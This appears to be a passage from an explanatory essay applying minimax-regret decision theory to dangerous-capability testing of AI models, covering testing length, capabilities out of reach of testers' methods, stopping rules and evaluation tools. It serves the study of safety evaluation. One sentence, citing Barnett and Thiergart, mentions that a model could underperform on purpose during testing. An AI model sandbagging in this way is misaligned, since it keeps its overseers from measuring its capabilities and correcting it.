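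They checked this with simulations based on a US job-training experiment. In a population of 5,000, putting half the people in the trial instead of a third reduced the chance of choosing the worse option from 32.6% to 29.7%. Total regret still rose, because the larger trial gave more people the worse option.

The result requires no prior and no limits, but it leaves a wide range of trial sizes. A planner with 20,000 people learns only that the trial should have no more than 6,667. If the planner also knows that the ratio of effect to noise is between 0.05 and 0.20, the range narrows to between 402 and 2,622.

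With three or more treatments, admissible trial sizes have an upper limit only if outcomes vary by exactly the same amount under each treatment. The limit is then about 34% of the population for three treatments and 40% for ten. If the variation differs even slightly between treatments, every trial size is admissible.

### Why the limit doesn't carry over to test runs

A developer can't apply the one-third limit by replacing people with test runs. If a released model were to answer a billion requests, the limit would allow 333 million test runs, which gives no useful guidance. The limit exists because people in a trial are part of the population that the planner wants to help. Nobody depends on the output of a test run, and running one doesn't reduce the number of people who can use the model later.

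The same difference removes one of the two failures that Kawato and Sakaguchi identify and changes the other. Regret was infinite because participants could receive an arbitrarily bad treatment, which doesn't happen in a test run. The tie came from unbounded noise, which corresponds in capability testing to a detection rate with no positive lower bound. In a test-and-roll trial, an uninformative test adds no expected loss, because giving each treatment to half the participants is as good on average as tossing a coin for everyone. An uninformative capability test still costs c per week, so the tie becomes a recommendation not to test.

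Adusumilli's setting is closer to the developer's, because each observation has a cost and the trial's participants don't count towards the population. The best sample there grows with the two-thirds power of the population. For a population of a billion, the best sample is on the order of a million, or 0.1%, and the percentage keeps falling as the population grows. The test-and-roll table shows a similar pattern when the limit on the effect is fixed. When the population grows tenfold, from 500 to 5,000, the best trial becomes between 4.4 and 5.3 times larger, compared with the 4.6 times predicted by the two-thirds power.

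The developer can use the same reasoning to choose a number of attempts. With harm proportional to the success rate, the largest regret in the running example was about 38/√n weeks after n attempts, not counting the attempts themselves. If each attempt costs a weeks, the total is an + 38/√n, which is lowest at

n = (19/a)^(2/3).

If each attempt takes a thousandth of a week, the developer should make about 710 attempts. They would take 0.7 weeks in total, and the largest regret would be about 2.1 weeks, far less than the 50 weeks from restricting immediately. If each attempt took ten times as long, 153 would be enough. If instead ten times as many people were going to use the model, making both kinds of mistake ten times as bad, the number would rise from 710 to about 3,300.

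## What if the testers' methods cannot reach the capability?

The calculations so far assume that testers who kept going would eventually find any capability the model has, which may be false. A model might write a working exploit only inside a scaffold that nobody has invented yet, and testers could run the old scaffolds for a year without success. When a test finds nothing, the testers may have made too few attempts or used the wrong methods, and more testing with the same methods would fix only the first problem.

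Let κ (kappa) be the out-of-reach share, the chance that the testers' methods can't find a capability that is present, however long they test. The chance of a miss after e weeks is then

κ + (1 − κ)·exp(−λe).

With κ at 3% and λ at 0.5 per week, the chance of a miss after four weeks is 16%, and about four fifths of that comes from too little testing. After 12.4 weeks the chance falls to 3.2%, and nearly all of it comes from methods that cannot reach the capability. The testers see the same run of failures either way, so they can't tell from the results which problem they have.

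Barnett and Thiergart describe several reasons testers may fail to elicit a capability. Testers may not know the technique that would elicit it, or may never have thought of the threat. They usually test a simpler proxy task instead of the dangerous one, and a model that fails the proxy might manage the real task in a different way. A model could also underperform on purpose. For misuse, κ needs to cover only the capabilities that attackers could elicit after release but testers couldn't elicit before it. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming that testers have elicited everything.

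### Data that leave the answer open

Econometricians call the same difficulty partial identification. In Burkina Faso, for example, the government scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 that ranked highest. Comparing villages on either side of the cutoff shows what a school achieves near it. Surveying more pupils there would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show what a school would achieve in a village that scored much lower.

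An analyst can use the data to draw conclusions about those villages only by assuming a limit on how quickly the results can change with the score. Kohei Yata does this in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*. For a plausible range of limits, the minimax regret choice is not to build schools in the top fifth of the villages that missed out.

*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) uses k for how much the data leave undetermined and σ for the noise in the estimate. A larger sample reduces σ but does not change k.

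Manski and Tetenov worked out what this does to the size of a clinical trial. Suppose the trial can't recruit a share κ of the patients whom the planner must treat, and nobody knows how those patients would respond. With n patients on each of two treatments, the largest regret of the empirical success rule is at most

(1 − κ) · range/√(2en) + κ · range,

where the range is the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes and e is again Euler's number. The first term shrinks as the trial grows, but the second doesn't. The bound can therefore guarantee a regret below the tolerance ε only if κ times the range is smaller than ε.

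The required sample grows quickly as κ approaches that limit. For a tolerance of five percentage points of survival, the formula gives 74 patients per treatment if the trial can recruit from the whole population, 433 if it misses 3% of the population, and 1,696 if it misses 4%. If the trial misses 5%, no number of patients is enough.

This bound is cautious, as Manski and Tetenov's other bounds are. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, found the exact answer for two treatments whose outcomes are success or failure. As the trial grows, the lowest achievable maximum regret falls to half the missing share and, more surprisingly, reaches that floor at a finite size. By Stoye's formula, regret stops falling at about 127 patients in total if the trial misses 10% of the population, and at about 567 if it misses 5%. If the trial misses half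 the population or more, enrolling more than one patient does not reduce regret further.

At that size, in the worst case, the two treatments work equally well for everyone the trial can reach and differ as much as possible for everyone else. Enrolling more patients would only confirm the tie among those the trial can reach. In smaller trials, chance variation is the bigger danger, and the planner can ignore the patients they cannot reach and follow the results.

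The planner may not know the missing share either. Stoye proves that minimax regret then uses the highest share the planner considers possible. If that share could be the whole population, the planner tosses a coin whatever the trial shows. Stoye calls this "unsettling", because a common argument for minimax regret is that maximin ignores data, and he concludes that this may not be the best argument for preferring minimax regret.

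### When a better trial leads to a less certain choice

A trial can mislead even if it reaches the right people, for example when its volunteers respond differently from the patients who will eventually get the drug. Stoye (2012) examined such trials in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*. In a simple version of the problem, the effect in the target population can differ from the effect in the trial by up to b in either direction.

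Opocher sets out the resulting rule. If b is below about 1.25 times the trial's standard error, the planner should follow the estimate as if the trial were perfect. Above that, the planner should randomise, favouring the treatment that looks better. If b is as large as the largest effect anyone considers possible, the planner should ignore the data and toss a fair coin.

Suppose b is 10 percentage points and the trial estimates that a new treatment is 4 points better. If the standard error is 10 points, the planner adopts the new treatment outright. If a larger trial gives the same estimate with a standard error of 4 points, the planner adopts it with only 72% probability.

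Yata explains why better data makes the planner less decisive. In some possible state, the trial would almost always favor the wrong choice, and a planner who followed its very precise estimate would almost always make the same large mistake. In a small trial, chance variation prevents this. A larger trial removes that variation, so the minimax-regret rule adds artificial noise to the estimate to replace it. The largest regret is 5 points, half of b, for every trial with a standard error below about 8 points, so adding patients beyond that precision does not reduce it.

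The rule also stops being unique at 1.25 standard errors, the same point at which randomising begins, according to *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025). In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, José Luis Montiel Olea, Chen Qiu and Jörg Stoye construct a second rule with the same largest regret as Stoye's. In the example with a standard error of 4 points, the second rule's chance of adopting the treatment rises linearly from 0% at an estimate of about −9.9 points to 100% at about 9.9. At an estimate of 10 points, the second rule always adopts the treatment, while Stoye's adopts it with a 93% chance. Any mixture of the two rules also has the same largest regret.

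Discarding inadmissible rules doesn't narrow the choice, because Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove that under partial identification every rule in their setting is admissible. They suggest breaking the tie by choosing the rule that randomises least often, since governments may dislike deciding policy by lottery. They also use that rule to ask how much hidden bias a study could contain before a planner should stop adopting whichever policy looks better. A developer needs a similar threshold for κ.

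### How large can κ be before testing stops being worthwhile?

Applying κ to elicitation is a new step, and none of these theorems covers it directly. If the developer tests for e weeks and releases the model when it finds nothing, its regret when the capability is present is

ce + L·[κ + (1 − κ)·exp(−λe)].

The best length is (1/λ) ln((1 − κ)λL/c), which is still about 12.4 weeks when κ is 3%. The largest regret changes much more, rising by about ten weeks for each percentage point of κ. The table uses the running example, and its last two columns cover the case where the developer can randomise between restricting at once and testing.

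| κ | Largest regret of the best test | Choice without randomising | Best lottery | Largest regret of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | Test | Restrict at once 5% of the time, otherwise test for 11.8 weeks | 13.8 |
| 1% | 24.4 | Test | Restrict 21%, otherwise test for 11.4 weeks | 19.5 |
| 2% | 34.4 | Test | Restrict 32%, otherwise test for 11.1 weeks | 23.6 |
| 3.56% | 50.0 | Tie | Restrict 45%, otherwise test for 10.7 weeks | 28.2 |
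| 5% | 64.3 | Restrict at once | Restrict 53%, otherwise test for 10.4 weeks | 31.2 |
| 10% | 114.2 | Restrict at once | Restrict 68%, otherwise test for 9.5 weeks | 37.2 |

A developer that won't randomise should therefore test only if κ is below about 3.6%. Above that, restricting the model at once has a lower maximum regret. Once κ reaches 5%, even free and unlimited testing couldn't justify a release, because the expected harm from capabilities the tests can't reach would be 5% of 1000, or 50 weeks, which equals the loss from restricting a harmless model. Cheaper or faster tests can therefore raise the 3.6% limit to at most 5%.

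The ceiling is roughly (B − 14.4)/L in the running example, where 14.4 is the largest regret when nothing is out of reach. It falls steeply as the possible harm, L, grows, and would be about 0.3% if L were 10,000. Testing is better than restricting for any L up to 5.3×10^10 when κ is zero, but only up to about 3,300 when κ is 1%. The stakes still hardly affect the length of a test, but for severe harms that earlier finding matters much less than whether the methods work.

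These figures treat κ as a known probability. A developer that distrusts probabilities could instead list "present but out of reach" as a separate state and give it no probability. Any plan that could end in release would then have a largest regret of at least 1000, so the developer would restrict the model without testing. To get any other answer, the developer has to justify an upper limit on κ, just as Stoye's planner needs a limit on the missing share. Minimax regret lets the developer avoid estimating how likely the model is to be dangerous, but the developer must still estimate how likely its methods are to fail, and that estimate may be just as hard to defend.

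Once κ is positive, the prior also matters more to a developer that minimises expected loss. When κ was zero, the testers with priors of 5% and 50% both preferred the 12.4-week test to either immediate option. With κ at 3%, the tester with the 50% prior would restrict the model immediately. That tester would run a test only if κ were below about 2.4%, whereas the tester with the 5% prior would still run a short test with κ as high as 86%. Maximin leads to restricting the model at every value of κ, so above 3.6% it leads to the same choice as minimax regret without randomisation.

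Randomising lowers the largest regret by only 0.6 when κ is zero, but by 18.8, from 50 to 31.2, when κ is 5%. The best lottery includes some chance of testing until κ reaches about 96%.

The lottery is still hard to recommend. With κ at 5%, it would release a dangerous model about 2.6% of the time. Anyone harmed by such a release could fairly ask why the developer drew lots when it could have restricted every such model. A developer that accepts this objection is left with the 3.6% ceiling.

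### Safeguards without proof of danger

Some developers have restricted models without establishing that the models were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had with earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was also cautious with Astra in August 2026.

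A developer following minimax regret would make these decisions if its κ was above the ceiling. Maximin would lead to the same decisions, as would expected loss with a high enough prior, so they aren't evidence that either company reasons in terms of regret. Both companies ran tests, although under the simple model they should have skipped them if they had known in advance that no result would reassure them.

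Precaution was also easier to justify in the 2025 cases than in the running example, because both companies could release their models with safeguards and most users could still benefit. If the loss from safeguards were equivalent to 20 weeks of testing instead of 50, the ceiling on κ would fall from 3.6% to about 0.6%.

A "Critical" rating of the kind OpenAI considered for Astra can cause a much larger loss, because it can halt development. If restricting a harmless model set development back 200 weeks, the ceiling would rise to about 19%. The developer with the most to lose from a restriction therefore has the most room to rely on weak tests, and that developer usually supplies the estimates of B and κ.

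Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would limit this freedom. They want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They think development should continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. In the running example, the assumption that the methods can reach the capability would need a probability of at least 96.4%. Minimax regret gives a way to calculate this threshold, but only after someone has estimated the losses.

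### Does this reward developers for not testing?

On this account, a developer with poor methods can restrict its model and save twelve weeks of work, while a developer with good methods has to do the testing. If every developer restricted its model instead of testing it, nobody would learn which models were dangerous or how to test the next one. That seems a bad result for a rule meant to guide testing.

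The simple model gives the developer only two final choices, so finding the capability changes nothing if the developer would restrict the AI anyway. In practice, a developer that found a working exploit could strengthen its safeguards, warn the owners of vulnerable software or stop training a successor. A success is conclusive however large κ is, because κ affects only what testers can infer from failure. Anthropic couldn't tell from its tests whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, but it could rule out a need for the next level up. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think evaluations are probably worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions, as long as developers don't use the results to argue that a model is safe.

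The developer should also put its effort into better methods. Suppose κ is 2% and the developer has finished a 12.4-week test. Continuing to 20 weeks would take another 7.6 weeks and reduce the expected harm from a miss by about 2. A new technique that lowered κ to 1% would reduce that expected harm by about 10.

The gain can be larger for a developer whose methods are too weak to justify testing. With κ at 10%, the developer restricts the model at once and has a largest regret of 50. If it were sure to lower κ to 1%, it could spend up to 25 weeks developing better methods, then run the usual test, and still have a largest regret below 50. If the work had only an even chance of succeeding, the developer could justify spending up to about 19 weeks on it, and would restrict the model if it failed.

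That last figure assumes the developer can tell whether the new methods worked, which is difficult. If a new technique finds something the old ones missed, the developer's earlier estimate of κ may have been too low. If it finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the technique may be no better than the old ones. To tell these apart, the developer needs positive controls that hide the capability in the ways a new model might.

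## When should testing stop if results arrive along the way?

So far the developer has chosen an amount of testing in advance and completed it regardless of the results. Testers rarely work this way. If the model writes a working exploit on the third day, they don't need another twelve weeks of testing to show that it can. Using the results to decide when to stop lowers the developer's largest regret, and in some cases changes the recommendation from restricting the model immediately to testing it. As before, the theorems below come from econometrics, and their application to elicitation is new.

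### Stopping at the first success

Suppose the developer sets a limit of e weeks but stops and restricts the model as soon as testing finds the capability. If the capability is absent, the testers find nothing and use all e weeks, so the regret is ce. If it is present, the test lasts (1 − exp(−λe))/λ weeks on average, and the regret is

(c/λ)(1 − exp(−λe)) + L·exp(−λe).

In the running example, the first term never exceeds 2, because testers take two weeks on average to find a capability that is present.

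Raising the limit by a week adds c to the regret if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, a higher limit always lowers the regret, because the extra week is used only if the testers still haven't found the capability, and its benefit is then far greater than c. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two regrets are equal, at about 9.7 weeks. Both regrets are then 9.7, compared with a largest regret of 14.4 for the fixed 12.4-week test.

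The limit gets shorter because stopping at the first success removes most of the time spent testing a dangerous model. In the fixed test, that model was the worst case, because the developer used every week and could still miss the capability. Now the weeks wasted on a harmless model matter as much as the danger of a miss. The shorter limit raises the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 0.8%. A developer that disliked this could stop at the first success but keep the 12.4-week limit. Its largest regret would be 12.4 instead of 9.7, and the expected harm from a miss would fall from 7.7 to 2.

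The lottery between testing and immediate restriction no longer helps. A developer with a prior of about 21% would minimise its expected loss by testing for up to 9.7 weeks. This plan has the same regret in both states, so no other plan, random or not, can have a lower maximum regret.

The next table compares the two kinds of test under the less favourable assumptions from earlier sections. In each case the developer restricts at once if the largest regret from testing is above 50.

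| Assumption | Best fixed test | Largest regret | Best limit when stopping at the first success | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of 0.5 | 12.4 weeks | 14.4 | 9.7 weeks | 9.7 |
| Detection rate of 0.1 | 46.1 weeks | 56.1 | 36.3 weeks | 36.3 |
| Slow tail | 42.7 weeks | 87.4 | 47.1 weeks | 47.1 |
| Rate of 0.5, 3% out of reach | 12.4 weeks | 44.4 | 19.4 weeks | 32.6 |
| Rate of 0.5, 5% out of reach | 12.3 weeks | 64.3 | 18.3 weeks | 52.9 |

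If the detection rate is 0.1 or the tail is slow, the developer would restrict the model rather than run a fixed test, but would choose a test that can end early over restricting the model. The slow-tail result is close, and a slightly larger L would reverse it. The option to stop early helps less with capabilities that the methods can't reach, because the testers never find them. This option raises the highest tolerable out-of-reach share from 3.6% to 4.7%.

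A developer that minimises expected loss should keep testing until its updated probability of danger falls to c/(λL), or 0.2%. This takes 3.2 weeks of failed elicitation with a prior of 1%, and 12.4 weeks with a prior of 50%. Minimax regret therefore no longer always leads to longer testing. A developer minimising expected loss with a 50% prior would continue for nearly three weeks after one using minimax regret had stopped.

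### When no single result settles the question

When the danger depends on how often the model succeeds, each attempt gives only a little evidence, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when it has enough.

Wald studied this kind of problem in the 1940s, as did Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick. In their version, the experimenter knows the two possible patterns of outcomes but not which option produces which. Adusumilli solves a more general version, in which the patterns are unknown too. The experimenter compares two options by taking observations one at a time, each at a cost c. After each result, the experimenter either chooses an option to observe next or stops and adopts one option for everyone. Regret is the loss from adopting the worse option plus the cost of the observations.

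The minimax-regret solution has three parts. First, the experimenter divides the observations between the options in proportion to their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀, and never changes the split in response to the results. Second, the experimenter stops when the number of observations times the difference in average outcomes, ignoring its sign, reaches

0.536 · (σ₁ + σ₀) · ((σ₁ + σ₀)/2c)^(1/3).

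Third, the experimenter adopts whichever option is ahead. Doubling the cost of an observation lowers the threshold by about a fifth. The formula is exact when information arrives continuously with normally distributed noise. Otherwise, it is a good approximation if each observation costs little compared with what is at stake.

Adusumilli proves this by finding the least favourable prior, which gives equal probability to two cases. One option is better in the first case and the other is better in the second, by the same amount of

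1.098 · (σ₁ + σ₀) · (2c/(σ₁ + σ₀))^(1/3).

Under this prior, observations from the two options are equally informative, so the experimenter loses nothing by using the fixed split. With that split, the regret from the stopping rule depends only on the gap between the options, and the prior uses the gap that maximizes it. Since the experimenter can't lower the regret under this prior and no other prior can raise it under this rule, the rule is minimax.

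Under the least favourable prior, the experimenter chooses the worse option 23.5% of the time, whatever the cost and noise of each observation. This error rate is high, but it applies when the gap between the options is so small that the loss from a mistake is small compared with the cost of further testing. Mistakes are much rarer when the gap is large. Under the same prior, stopping early takes 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed sample with the same expected loss from wrong choices.

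The threshold also stays the same however long the experiment has run. With a bell-shaped prior, a long run of results that favours neither option suggests that the two are about equally good, so the experimenter should stop and pick one. The least favourable prior rules out equally good options, so the experimenter treats the same results as noise and continues as if the experiment had just begun. The experiment therefore lasts longest on average when the options are equally good and the choice doesn't matter.

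A developer measures only one unknown, the model's success rate, and compares it with a known tolerable rate, so σ₀ is set to zero. In the running example, the tolerable rate is 4.8% and the standard deviation of a single attempt near that rate is 0.213. If each attempt takes a thousandth of a week, the threshold is 5.5 successes. The developer restricts the model if the number of successes minus 4.8% of the number of attempts reaches 5.5, and releases it if that difference reaches −5.5.

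The developer would release the model after 116 attempts if all of them failed. Each success would add 21 attempts to that number. The developer would restrict the model after six successes if they all came within the first ten attempts.

The best fixed test used about 710 attempts for every model. The test that can stop early takes about 12 attempts on average if the model succeeds half the time, and about 670 if its success rate is exactly the tolerable rate. Most of the saving comes from models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The largest regret falls only from 2.1 weeks to 1.8, because the worst case is a model whose success rate is about half a percentage point from the tolerable rate, and testing that model still takes about 600 attempts.

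These figures are rough because the normal approximation is less accurate with only a few successes. They also assume independent attempts, so 116 failures from a handful of prompts would be much weaker evidence.

### What is another round of testing worth?

Testers often work in rounds and can stop only at the end of one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano study one such case, the choice between acting on a first study and paying for a second. They note that checking a continuous stopping rule only at the end of each round isn't minimax optimal, so testing in rounds needs a rule designed for it.

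The first study gives an estimate and a standard error. Under minimax regret, the researcher should act at once if the estimate is more than a certain number of standard errors from the point of indifference, and otherwise run the second study. The table gives this cutoff for several costs.

| Cost of the second study, as a share of the first study's standard error | Cutoff if the second study is equally precise | Cutoff if the second study would settle the question |
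|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.88 | 5.56 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.28 |

The cutoff falls as the second study gets more expensive. If a second, equally precise study costs a quarter of a standard error, the researcher should never run it and should choose whichever option did better in the first study, however small the difference.

Reading the table in reverse gives the break-even cost of a second study, which Epanomeritakis and Viviano call the A-value, or abstention value. A weaker result has a higher A-value. For a given p-value, the A-value is proportional to the standard error, because a less precise study can lead to larger mistakes.

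Suppose a developer in the running example has made 630 attempts at a task and the model has succeeded 27 times. At the tolerable rate it would have succeeded 30 times on average, so the evidence slightly favours releasing the model. The standard error of the success rate is 0.85 percentage points, which is equivalent to 8.9 weeks of testing in losses. For a result 0.56 standard errors below the tolerable rate, as here, the break-even testing time in the table is about 5% of a standard error, or 0.45 weeks. Another 630 attempts would take 0.63 weeks, so the developer should release the model now.

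If the model had succeeded 29 times, the result would be only 0.19 standard errors below the tolerable rate. The A-value would then be between 0.9 and 1.3 weeks, and the second round would be worth running.

A developer that could stop after any attempt would continue in both cases, since both counts are well within 5.5 successes of the tolerable level. It can do so because continuing doesn't commit it to running all 630 attempts. Flexible testing is therefore worth some effort to arrange.

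The A-value also shows that the usual significance cutoff of 1.96 standard errors is right only if an equally precise second study costs about 0.15% of a standard error, or if a study that settled the question would cost about 7%. For the developer, 0.15% comes to about two and a quarter hours for the whole second round, or 13 seconds per attempt. Someone running short automated tasks overnight might stay within that limit if the delay didn't matter, but a team of specialists working on a new scaffold could not.

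The conventional cutoff is a poor guide to the value of more data, as a medical example shows. Epanomeritakis and Viviano divided 19,285 patients from a trial of aspirin after stroke into eight groups by age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on survival included zero in every group, so by the conventional test all eight results were inconclusive. The A-value for a follow-up with 1,000 patients ranged from about $0.4 million for men in their seventies to $2 billion for women over 80. These values assume that each decision would affect 100,000 future patients. At a price of $42 million, another trial was justified for five groups. For the other three, the recommendation was to give aspirin without waiting.

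The method extends to several rounds of testing. Early on, when many rounds remain, the researcher should demand strong evidence before acting, then accept weaker evidence as fewer rounds remain. The tolerable rate may not fully reflect how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. If so, the developer would use two cutoffs and need stronger evidence to release than to restrict.

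### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Optstop, a tool that the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2026, lets AI testers stop early by applying the Bayesian rule proposed in *Knowing When to Stop*. AISI explains in *Optimal stopping*, its article introducing the tool, that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. The institute has also found that fixed budgets can make models look less capable than they are.

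The evaluator chooses how narrow the credible interval must be before testing stops. This interval is the range that contains the true score with a given probability, 97% by default. The tool stops repeating a single question when its interval is narrow enough, and stops a whole set of questions when the interval for the set is. A second rule ends the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither condition holds, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

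*Knowing When to Stop* reports tests of a tool that stops an evaluation once the interval around the score is narrower than five percentage points. The nine test settings combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance, and each had about 200 questions repeated ten times. All 2,000 or so runs in each setting took place, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

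That is a large saving for measuring ordinary performance. But a model that almost never succeeds also produces a narrow interval very quickly, so testing could stop before a single rare success, which AISI warns may be "the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which forces the evaluation to continue.

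The nine main tests never triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* tests it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the evaluation stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the evaluation continued for 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%.

This is encouraging, but the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the tool's default threshold is 1%. An estimate of 2.7% after 120 runs is above that default, so the safeguard might not have started in time under the default setting. An evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous capability should probably raise the threshold.

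Because optstop ignores how bad a mistake would be, it can also run too many attempts when the decision is easy and too few when it is hard. For a model that succeeds half the time, the usual formula for independent attempts gives about 1,900 attempts for a 97% interval five points wide. The developer in the running example would restrict that model after about 12. Near the tolerable rate of 4.8%, where the decision is hardest, the precision target takes only about 340 attempts, while the minimax-regret rule takes about 670 on average.

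An evaluator could narrow this gap by setting a tighter target near the danger threshold and a looser one elsewhere. Designing data collection around a decision can greatly reduce regret. Higbee (2026), in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, estimates that a second wave of a school-subsidy experiment, designed for choosing the subsidy, would reduce the final policy's regret by up to 70%. Higbee averages regret over a prior instead of minimising its maximum, but designing for the decision also helps under minimax regret.

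Optstop is still useful in dangerous-capability testing, because many evaluations are done to describe a model rather than to decide whether to release it. Testers could use the compute it saves on those evaluations to improve elicitation elsewhere.

### Does the plan still make sense once results are in?

All of these minimax-regret rules assume that the developer chooses a plan before testing and follows it. Suppose the developer reaches the end of its 9.7 weeks, has found nothing, and redoes the calculation before releasing the model. The weeks already spent are lost whether or not the model is dangerous, so they don't affect the choice. The capability may still be present or absent, and λ and L haven't changed. The calculation is therefore the same as before, and the result is again up to 9.7 more weeks of testing.

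The calculation would recommend the same thing at the end of those weeks and at every later date, so a developer that kept recalculating would never release a harmless model.

Repeated failures make the dangerous state less likely but never impossible, and minimax regret without a prior doesn't depend on how likely each state is. Updating a prior avoids this. Someone who began with a 21% probability of the dangerous state, the least favourable prior for this problem, would have reached 0.2% after 9.7 weeks and would be content to stop. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that their rule likewise remains optimal after every result for someone who updates the least favourable prior.

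This shows that the plan is coherent, but it may not persuade the developer to follow it. The 21% is only a by-product of the calculation, so on release day the developer has no particular reason to act as if it believed that figure.

A decision criterion is dynamically consistent if a plan that was best at the start remains best as information arrives. Minimax regret often fails this condition. In an example from *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), a diner's plan for minimising the largest regret is to choose rice if only rice and stir-fry are available. When only those two dishes remain, rice has a largest regret of 3 and stir-fry has one of 2, so the diner now prefers stir-fry. This is related to Chernoff's objection, because the diner now measures regret against a shorter menu.

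One response is to plan backwards from the last decision, keeping only plans that the person would later carry out. Regret could then be measured against every plan available at the start, or only against those the person would have followed. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* finds both benchmarks defensible.

Another way to prevent reversals is to restrict the set of priors. The usual condition, called rectangularity, roughly requires the set to allow every combination of beliefs about what the data will show and beliefs held after seeing it. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) proves that a version of this condition prevents reversals when people minimise regret. A single prior always satisfies the condition, but for larger sets it generally isn't obvious whether reversals can occur. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014)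 shows that without such a condition, the minimax choice may even be to ignore relevant information.

A third approach changes how people update. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* proposes update rules that keep the original plan optimal for several such criteria, including minimax regret with a set of priors. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) instead changes the criterion. It finds that advice from rules with good worst-case guarantees before the data arrive may not be credible afterwards, and proposes a form of minimax regret that avoids this. To use it, the decision-maker has to specify a probability distribution over the possible results and the set of beliefs they would use after each one. For a developer without a prior, these may be as hard to defend as a prior.

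Adusumilli argues that the minimax-regret stopping rule can be made consistent over time, but that consistency matters less when the experimenter can commit to a plan. Drug regulators, for example, require companies to specify an adaptive trial's rules in advance and enforce those rules. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also assume commitment and give similar examples, including funding agencies that set their approval standards before a study's results are reported.

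AI developers are less bound to follow a plan, because a company can amend its own safety policy. With a release date approaching, it is also more likely to stop testing too early than to continue indefinitely. Publishing the limit and the stopping rule before testing begins would help with both problems, because outsiders could see if the company departed from the published plan.

The developer should change the testing limit if it discovers that the numbers behind the plan were wrong, but not because of a run of failures, which the plan already allows for. Suppose that after five weeks a positive control shows that the detection rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The developer should calculate the limit it would have set on the first day with the correct rate, which is about 17.3 weeks, and test for up to another 12.3 weeks. Counting from the first day keeps the limit from moving later each time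 someone repeats the calculation.

Testing may need to start over when a new elicitation technique appears, because weeks of failure with the old methods provide little evidence about what the new one would find. The developer could define in advance what counts as a new technique, so that testing starts over for a much better scaffold but not for a slightly reworded prompt.

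## What do measurements say about the numbers the rule needs?

The running example assumes that testers find a capability at a rate of 0.5 per week, a figure chosen for illustration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) described the right amount of elicitation as an open question. Since then, testers have published a good deal about how success rises with computing power and what a test run costs. They know much less about how often their methods fail altogether, and very little about the losses B and L.

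*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is an early attempt at modelling detection. It places dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and gives each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which the available tests would detect it. The chance of missing that a model has passed a danger threshold is then exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. This has the same form as exp(−λe), but S depends on how well the tests cover the scale rather than on weeks of work, as λe does.

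In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at 5 on a scale of 10. Tests with the same modest sensitivity at every level would miss the crossing a little under 10% of the time. If the tests became much weaker above level 6, they would miss it about 40% of the time. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only to show how the model works, and they expect real sensitivities to be difficult to measure.

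### Does success keep rising with computing power?

The most detailed measurements come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right.

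The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. The last column, calculated from the others, puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
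| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from twelve tasks and varies widely between models.

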